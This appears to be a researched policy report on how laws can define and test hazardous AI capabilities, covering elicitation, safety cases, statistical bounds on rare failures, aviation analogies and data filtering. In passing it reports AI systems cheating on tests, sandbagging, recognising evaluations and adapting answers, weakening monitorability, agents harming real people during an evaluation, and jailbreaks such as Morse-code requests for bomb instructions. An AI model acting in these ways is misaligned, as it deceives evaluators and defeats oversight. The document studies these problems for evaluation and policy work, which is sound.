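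A dispute over the baseline affected two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to the models and Anthropic then disabled both for everyone. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that got a model to find software flaws, and objected that other public models could find the same flaws without one. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added. Anthropic later proposed a scale that scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time.

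A law that forbids a capability needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise a model could stop counting as having the capability just because a rival released something similar. Comparison with released models helps with a separate decision, whether withholding this model would protect anyone. SB 1047's June text came close to a fixed baseline by leaving every covered model without an exemption out of the comparison, so a company could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's dangerous one. If the best released model in the example were covered and not exempt, its 28% would be irrelevant, and the developer would have to compare its own model with the internet and with weaker AI.

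### The dual-use objection

Some critics thought that no definition of this kind could work, because the danger comes from how people use a model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs* by comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot cause harm or a model that people cannot adapt for harm. Ng concluded that regulation should target applications. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, similarly compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose makers cannot prevent all misuse.

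Howard later refined this by distinguishing between releasing a model's weights and deploying a system that uses them. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them as part of a system. He therefore proposed applying the bill's safety duties to deployed systems, including those a company uses internally, but not to the release of weights.

Wiener replied that the bill addressed only marginal risk. Ng's motor adds little risk because bomb makers can buy motors elsewhere, and a word processor only helps a terrorist write faster. Neither makes mass murder significantly easier than it would otherwise be, so the comparisons don't show that the definition would catch ordinary tools.

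The reply answers only part of the objection. The knowledge that helps one person design a vaccine may help another design a pathogen, and a model that can give significant help with one may also give it with the other. The definition covers such a model regardless of its benefits. Those benefits could count only later, when someone decides whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. But rules on use also have a weakness, since a person planning an attack is already breaking the law and will not comply with another one. Brookings treated the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a genuine disagreement.

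### The model and the software around it

Howard's case for regulating systems has some experimental support. Riegler and colleagues wrote a small program with nine planted security flaws and set a language model to find them. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A full software pipeline that combined the model with hand-made search rules and prepared test inputs found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the same model found none of the flaws if it had to make the program crash, and two if it only had to point to the faulty line.

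The perfect score is weak evidence about other programs, because the researchers had refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws. They also tested only one size of model, so they can't say whether a larger one would have succeeded alone. The gap between the two set-ups is more informative, but the model contributed so little that the experiment mainly shows how much conventional software can do. AgentFlow, another study the researchers cite, is better evidence that model and software produce a capability together. It used the same model throughout, and success rates on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the software around the model.

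An evaluator who reports a single score for a model combined with other software may credit the model with abilities that belong mostly to the software. SB 1047's June text required developers to anticipate these combinations, since it counted added software as a post-training modification. The August text excluded harm from combined software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause it. To apply this exclusion, a tester would need to remove the model and measure how much worse the rest of the system performs. Riegler and colleagues instead removed the hand-made parts, though they also report that the one find credited to the model in the full pipeline duplicated another component's.

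Riegler and colleagues would place the duty to assess a combined system on whoever builds the software around the model, because that person controls the system and can foresee what it will do. European law does not clearly cover this person. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and adding software uses none. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore any such duty, so they still consider restrictions on models necessary. They also want developers of open-weight models to test them thoroughly before release, since developers cannot control what others build afterwards.

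## Why a capability test shows the least a model can do, not the most

Once a rule has defined a hazardous capability, the developer has to test for it, usually by giving the model tasks and recording how it does. If the model succeeds and the scoring is sound, it can do the task. But a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it, and someone else may later get the same model to succeed.

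Let C again be all the conditions in which somebody might use the model, and T the smaller set that the testers try. Write s(c) for the model's success rate at a task under condition c. A determined attacker looks for the condition that works best, so the number that matters is the highest s(c) anywhere in C. The testers find only the highest s(c) in T. Since T is part of C,

highest s(c) in T ≤ highest s(c) in C

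and an accurate test therefore puts a floor under the model's capability. The true value may lie just above the floor or far above it, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

The inequality applies to a single task. Rules are concerned with real attacks, but testers cannot stage those, so they often use easier tasks instead. On these, a failure can be more informative than a success. A model that cannot break into a simplified office network probably cannot break into a real one, but real defences may still stop a model that can. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, says that doing well in its simulated networks does not establish a dangerous level of skill, but doing badly strongly suggests that the model lacks something an attacker would need. Testers may therefore miss an ability because they didn't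 try hard enough, or mistake success at an easy task for the ability to do harm.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a small criminal group shut down a water utility. The testers begin with a threat model, which describes who would attack, with what resources, and at which steps they would need help. They test only what the threat model covers. If they assume that the group will ask for malicious code, they may never check whether the model can talk an employee into giving up a password. They can also exaggerate the danger by imagining a group that retrains the model with expert data, when the real group could do little more than type questions.

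Next they choose proxy tasks, such as breaking into a replica of the utility's network or answering exam questions about industrial software. The model looks more dangerous than it is if the proxy leaves out the hardest part of the attack, and safer than it is if the proxy includes a difficulty that an attacker could avoid.

Many proxies are benchmarks, standard sets of questions used to compare models. The best-known ones barely test the capabilities that worry legislators. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber skills, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself,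 or carry out AI research. The best-covered capability was handling images and sound as well as text, with 9,502 questions, but most of these only described a picture in words.

When sorting a sample that experts had also labelled, the model found about three-quarters of the capabilities the experts had marked, so the true counts may be somewhat higher, though hardly enough to matter. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. The six mainly test general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. They don't include the specialist biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, which OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the researchers' survey. A developer that relied only on these six would have almost no evidence about weapons, but the leading developers do run other tests.

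Question format also matters. *FUSE* measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which show the model the right answer among the options. Its scores are therefore an upper bound on what the model could recall without help, but they don't measure its knowledge of facts the questions leave out.

### How much elicitation adds

After choosing the tasks, the testers try to bring out the model's best performance. They can switch off its refusals, improve the prompts, allow more time for reasoning, and add tools such as a web browser. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets a model work through a long task by planning, acting and checking the results. The most expensive option is to train the model further on similar tasks.

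Refusals alone can make a test worthless as a measure of capability. The released version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology. It then outscored human experts on the same questions.

AgentFlow's results varied widely with a single model, which suggests that scaffolds can matter almost as much. In its first trends report, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still counted scaffolding as a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

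*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses public results to estimate how much a poor set-up lowers a model's performance. Its starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8% of the problems on a software-repair benchmark. The paper estimates that about 90% of that performance remains with weaker reasoning settings, 69% with poorer tools and 53% with a poorer scaffold. These estimates are rough because each comparison also involves a change to an older or weaker model, which accounts for some of the loss.

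Suppose a capability test has nine features, and each brings out 95% of what it could. If their effects are independent, the test captures 0.95^9, or 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. Real features interact, and a strong one may make up for a weak one, but several shortcuts in testing that each look harmless could together hide most of a capability.

Published research often leaves out the details readers need to correct for this. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor examined in full, about a fifth stated whether the testers had switched reasoning on. Roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one then available. A legislator who reads that AI cannot do something may be reading about an outdated model tested without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not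 repeat the experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score. When several methods stop helping, testers have some reason to think they are near the model's limit, at least for the methods they know.

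Safety precautions can also make a test understate what a model can do. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened internet access before resuming most of its testing around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The restrictions were clearly justified, but a model may now do worse in the test than it would for a criminal who gives it unrestricted internet access.

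### Scores, thresholds and the real world

Scoring also introduces errors. A grader may overlook a working solution because it takes an unexpected form. A model may also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in this way, which METR found by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. Leaked answers inflate scores too. Prandi and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data included material from two mathematics benchmarks.

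Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, and these graders can make large errors. On a 100-point scale, the AI judge in *FUSE* rated models 23.8 points better at resisting misuse than human experts did, and rated their answers 18.4 points more harmful. The judge put the models in roughly the same order as the experts did, so *FUSE* uses it to rank models and not to measure their absolute risk.

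The testers then compare the score with a threshold, often based on the performance of human experts. If the experts worked without their usual tools, the model will look more capable than it is. But a model that falls short of experts can still be dangerous, since a novice may need much less than expert help. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can also be dangerous despite its very low average score, because an attacker who can try fifty times needs only one success.

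Finally, somebody has to judge what the result means outside the laboratory. Real users try things that testers didn't think of. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff, mentions a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. A test can also be easier than real conditions, as with the simulated networks that Wallace and colleagues used.

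### The inability argument

A developer that claims a capability is absent has to combine the model's failures on tests with assumptions. It usually does this in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It has a top-level claim, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack", evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

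An inability argument relies on what the model can't do. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, contrast it with a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent disaster even if the model has the ability, and a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model not making the attempt. They offer two ways to show that an AI system is unable to manipulate employees of the company that built it. Either the model consistently fails manipulation tests after skilled testers have tried to bring out its best performance, or it lacks something manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people believe.

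Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, where engineers design parts to a specification and can trace how the failure of one would affect the others. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, so they cannot derive an inability from the design. They have to infer it from attempts that failed, and the inference depends on at least six assumptions:

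1. The threat model includes every important way in which the model could help an attacker.
2. An attacker would have to perform the steps that the proxy tasks represent, and the proxies are no harder than the real steps.
3. The testers brought out at least as much ability as attackers will while the model is in use.
4. The scoring did not miss successes, and the testers ran enough trials to notice rare ones.
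5. The model was not deliberately underperforming.
6. Nobody will later modify the model in a way that adds the missing ability.

If any of these assumptions is false, the model may have the capability even though it failed every test. The test results don't establish any of them, so each needs separate evidence. That evidence is easy to provide for a weak model. If a model cannot answer questions from a school biology textbook, a regulator has little need to check whether better prompting would let it design a pathogen. For a model that already knows most of the relevant science, the argument that it lacks the capability depends on a few remaining gaps, which better elicitation might close.

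Many specialists doubt that existing tests can support such an argument. *The Singapore Consensus* calls them "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The group repeated this judgement when it met again in May 2026, and added that established methods could not provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. The judgement is fair for frontier models, because the third and fifth assumptions in particular are so hard to confirm. Taken literally, it is too strong, since it would apply even to a tiny model that can barely write a paragraph.

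### OpenAI's attempt at an upper estimate

OpenAI tested the third assumption before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played the attacker, training the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reasoned that if OpenAI's own specialists could not make the model dangerous, other people probably couldn't either. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

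The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering questions from public and private collections. They also trained it to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures, because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at this task. For cybersecurity, the model practised on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

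The main comparison for the retrained gpt-oss was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 in cybersecurity, but the biology results were closer.

| Compared with | Tests | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
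|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3 | Four SecureBio tests | About the same on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts | Long-form biology questions | Better |
| Human experts | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

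This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, especially for an open-weight model. But it is still only an estimate of the most the model can do, limited by what one team could do in 2025. The weights will remain available for years while training methods and tools improve, and a government could spend far more than the assumed attacker.

The conclusion also depends on an earlier judgement about o3. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI believed, a model that matched it on SecureBio's tests may be too. o3 may have been only slightly below High in biology, since OpenAI had recently treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area. The researchers also did not retrain gpt-oss to speed up AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks. They thought the model was far from High in AI research and that further training was unlikely to change this.

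Some of the study's choices exaggerate the danger. Assembling the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the retrained model probably overstates what a novice could do alone. The researchers also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which understates what those models can do and makes releasing gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did. Even so, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

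### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, where a model fails a test it could have passed. A model can do this without anything like human cunning, because it may have learned from the way its developer rewarded it to act differently when a task resembles a test.

Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR checked whether the model was sandbagging, or strategically underperforming on tests. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's cooperation and partly on reasoning that reviewers could read and trust.

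Reviewers may not be able to rely for long on reading a model's reasoning to detect sandbagging. AISI's researchers have been tracking how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, often by reading its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their work is about supervising agents in use, but detecting sandbagging this way depends on some of the same properties.

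Models also recognise tests more often than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI has observed something similar in its own newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and a model that recognises a test may give the answers that evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can show a model that it is being tested.

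These findings cast the most doubt on tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere. They cast less doubt on capability tests, since noticing a test is different from failing it on purpose. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, because a model that always suspects one cannot pick out the real ones. But awareness of tests makes selective underperformance possible, and it weakens one version of the inability argument. Dassanayake and colleagues list situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, as one requirement for manipulation. A developer could hardly claim that a model lacks it if the model regularly recognizes that it may be under evaluation.

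Retraining a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, offers some protection against it failing tasks on purpose, because the training rewards it for succeeding at them. But reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur at least occasionally, so it may not uncover an ability the model never shows during training.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. If a model solves nearly every task, its actual ability could be much higher than its score indicates. METR has had this problem with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took METR's human contractors eight hours or less, so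 the tasks could not distinguish well between models that could reliably complete work of that length.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Because it marks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a model can also complete some much longer tasks, though less reliably, and that may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

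METR also gave models tasks that can't be graded automatically. When it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest a real weakness in judgement, but as with other capability tests, better elicitation might have improved them, and relying on human graders' opinions adds more uncertainty. A developer could not safely rely on these results to show that a model cannot plan a long, complicated attack.

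Longer tasks are also slow and expensive to calibrate, because someone has to pay skilled people to complete them or estimate how long they would take. If a task takes a specialist four months, the best models' time horizon would more than double before the specialist finished, at the rate METR measured.

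## How many clean tests a near-zero claim would need

Suppose a developer has solved every problem of elicitation and scoring, and its model passes every test. The model could still fail by giving hazardous help on a later request, because a rare failure may not have shown up in testing. Statistics can't rule this out, but it can put an upper limit on how often the model fails.

### The rule of three

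Let p be the probability that the model fails any one test. Assume that p is the same for every test and that the tests are independent, so one result tells you nothing about the next. The model passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians discard every value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

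(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because the original rate is high.

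For large n there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that a clean trial does not show that the drug is free of them.

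| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time to grade the 95% set at one answer a minute, without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

No finite number of tests brings the bound to zero, because 0.05^(1/n) is less than 1 for every finite n. Ten times as many tests only make the bound about ten times smaller. Changing the confidence level doesn't help either, since the formula gives zero only if 1 replaces 0.05, which means 0% confidence.

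Suppose the developer runs 3,000 clean tests, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. If customers then send ten million comparable requests, the model could fail up to about 10,000 times. The true number may well be zero, but these tests alone cannot rule out 10,000. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would also give an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

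A law that sets a maximum failure rate also has to specify what the rate is measured against. At one failure per billion requests, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. A limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per year, or over the model's whole life, would be far stricter.

### Why the formula suits AI badly

The formula applies to independent tests, but many AI tests are near copies of each other. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, they have in effect run only 30 tests. The bound is then almost 10%, about a hundred times higher than it would be for 3,000 independent tests.

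The bound also depends on how well graders detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If graders notice only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles. If they always overlook one kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

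The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also repeated 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, up to 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful default answer to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and a single false alarm in 10,000 tries was enough to count a request, so the 74% and 18% figures may be somewhat too high. The requests included ordinary crimes such as writing a phishing email, so the experiment is better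 evidence about how refusals fail than about mass-casualty weapons.

Attackers cause a deeper problem, because they don't pick prompts at random. If one prompt in a million always unlocks instructions for a weapon, testers who draw 3,000 prompts at random have a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker may find one by studying what nearly works and then post it online, and everyone who copies it will succeed. The rule of three bounds the average success rate over the conditions that the testers sampled, but a capability depends on the highest success rate, which can be far above the average.

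The formula is therefore more useful for safeguards than for capabilities. A company can reasonably estimate how often its model gives harmful answers to ordinary customers if it samples their requests fairly.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They first alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then collect answers from this unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

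probability that the original model gives this answer ÷ probability that the unsafe version gives it

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers gives the original model's failure rate on that request.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 clean answers to exclude a rate that high. But the estimate will probably be too low unless the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

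In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the different question of how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than its testers tried. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the model refuses almost every time. They then take the ten highest probabilities and rescale them with two logarithms. The rescaled values should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

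To test this, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, the average error was larger, about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude). About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

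A forecast within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to delay a release or test further, but it is much too rough to support a claim of near-zero risk. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt, and a new kind of jailbreak may not fall near the line.

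Finding examples of rare behaviour is hard too. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of building a sampler that produces realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until it has examples of the behaviour and then fine-tunes the model on them. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the baseline would need about a million answers to find its first example.

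### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has worked with a near-zero target for decades. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued its guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* alongside rule changes in 2024. Under this guidance, each aircraft system failure that would kill two or more people must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

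The number comes from the Concorde programme in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

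Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing cannot show that software meets the target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so engineers would have to test one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

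Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Engineers can plot how a program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs, and extend the trend. For one real program, finding the last bug they would need to fix would have taken 340,000 years. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. An AI developer who multiplies a content filter's failure rate by the rate at which the model fails to refuse also assumes independence, but one well-disguised request may get past both.

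Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe. Someone who has watched a program run without failure for a certain time, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, that person would need to have already watched a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours would have to be almost convinced before testing that the program is that reliable.

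A good track record provides limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that has built ten harmless models could therefore be about 92% sure that the eleventh would be harmless, but only if it resembled the others. Frontier models are meant to be more capable than their predecessors, so the resemblance is weakest in capability, the property the safety rule is concerned with.

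AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A company that already answers billions of requests a day could perhaps run three billion tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had similarly made very long simulated tests of ordinary software possible. The doubt then became whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results could be trusted. With three billion AI tests, the grader would have to miss almost nothing, and the prompts would have to resemble those of future attackers.

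### What aviation relies on besides testing

Aircraft designers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that the failure would not cause a catastrophe. They add backups, isolate systems so that one failure doesn't cause another, leave margins for the unexpected, and give the crew warnings and procedures. The FAA treats probability calculations as a supplement to these measures and to engineering judgement. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

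The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a planned process of checking for mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. The checks are stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. Manufacturers also reassess safety when they modify an aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were asking for a very low failure probability and then certifying software on evidence that could not demonstrate it. By 2011 they still saw little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped. The FAA can reply that decades of service have shown the resulting level of safety is acceptable. That record is good evidence for aircraft similar to those already flying, but it existed only after people had flown in them.

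AI developers lack much of what makes this approach work. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a critical system's reliability only if they design it to be analysed, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. A language model has no such parts. New aircraft usually reuse proven designs, whereas a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The FAA's analysis also leaves out sabotage, while rules on hazardous capabilities largely concern people who want to cause harm. Developers can monitor how customers use a hosted model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but they cannot recall an open-weight model.

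Another option is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, never let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. A rule for AI could similarly cap the credit a developer gets for clean tests, however many it runs.

Littlewood and Strigini's later paper also separates a low failure rate from the absence of a fault. Evidence of careful design can make it more likely that software has no dangerous fault at all, even though it does not show that the software fails only once in a billion hours. Similarly, evidence that a model is generally weak can make it more likely that the model lacks a hazardous capability altogether. "We are 99% sure that the ability is absent" differs from "the model fails in fewer than 1% of tests" because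 the first claim allows that the true failure rate may be exactly zero, although the developer can never be certain that it is.

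## Removing dangerous knowledge, and whether it stays removed

Developers have better grounds for saying that a model lacks an ability if they took steps to prevent or remove it. One step is data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Another is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose something it has learned. Developers still have to test the result, but tests that find no dangerous ability are more convincing when the model has never seen the material it would need to give dangerous help.

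### The steps of each method

A developer that filters its training data first decides which material is dangerous. It then uses labelled examples of dangerous and harmless text to build a classifier, a program that scores each document. It discards the documents that score above a cut-off and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A stricter cut-off removes more dangerous material but also more harmless science. Researchers measure the effect of filtering by training a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison, because a filtered model that fails a biology test might have failed it without filtering too.

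Unlearning starts with a finished model, so a developer can use it after an evaluation finds a problem, without retraining the model from scratch. The developer gathers examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Further training then disrupts how the model internally processes the first set while keeping its processing of the second set steady. The developer tries to stop after the model has lost the unwanted ability but before it starts to lose related ones.

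*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines what a model learns about an unwanted subject to a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects than data filtering caused.

### How much filtering removes

Researchers at Anthropic found a modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one with and one without harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the questions could detect:

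(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier on documents written by an AI model, and a large language model given a written definition of harmful content was the most accurate. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. A classifier's accuracy on artificial examples is therefore weak evidence about what the finished model will know.

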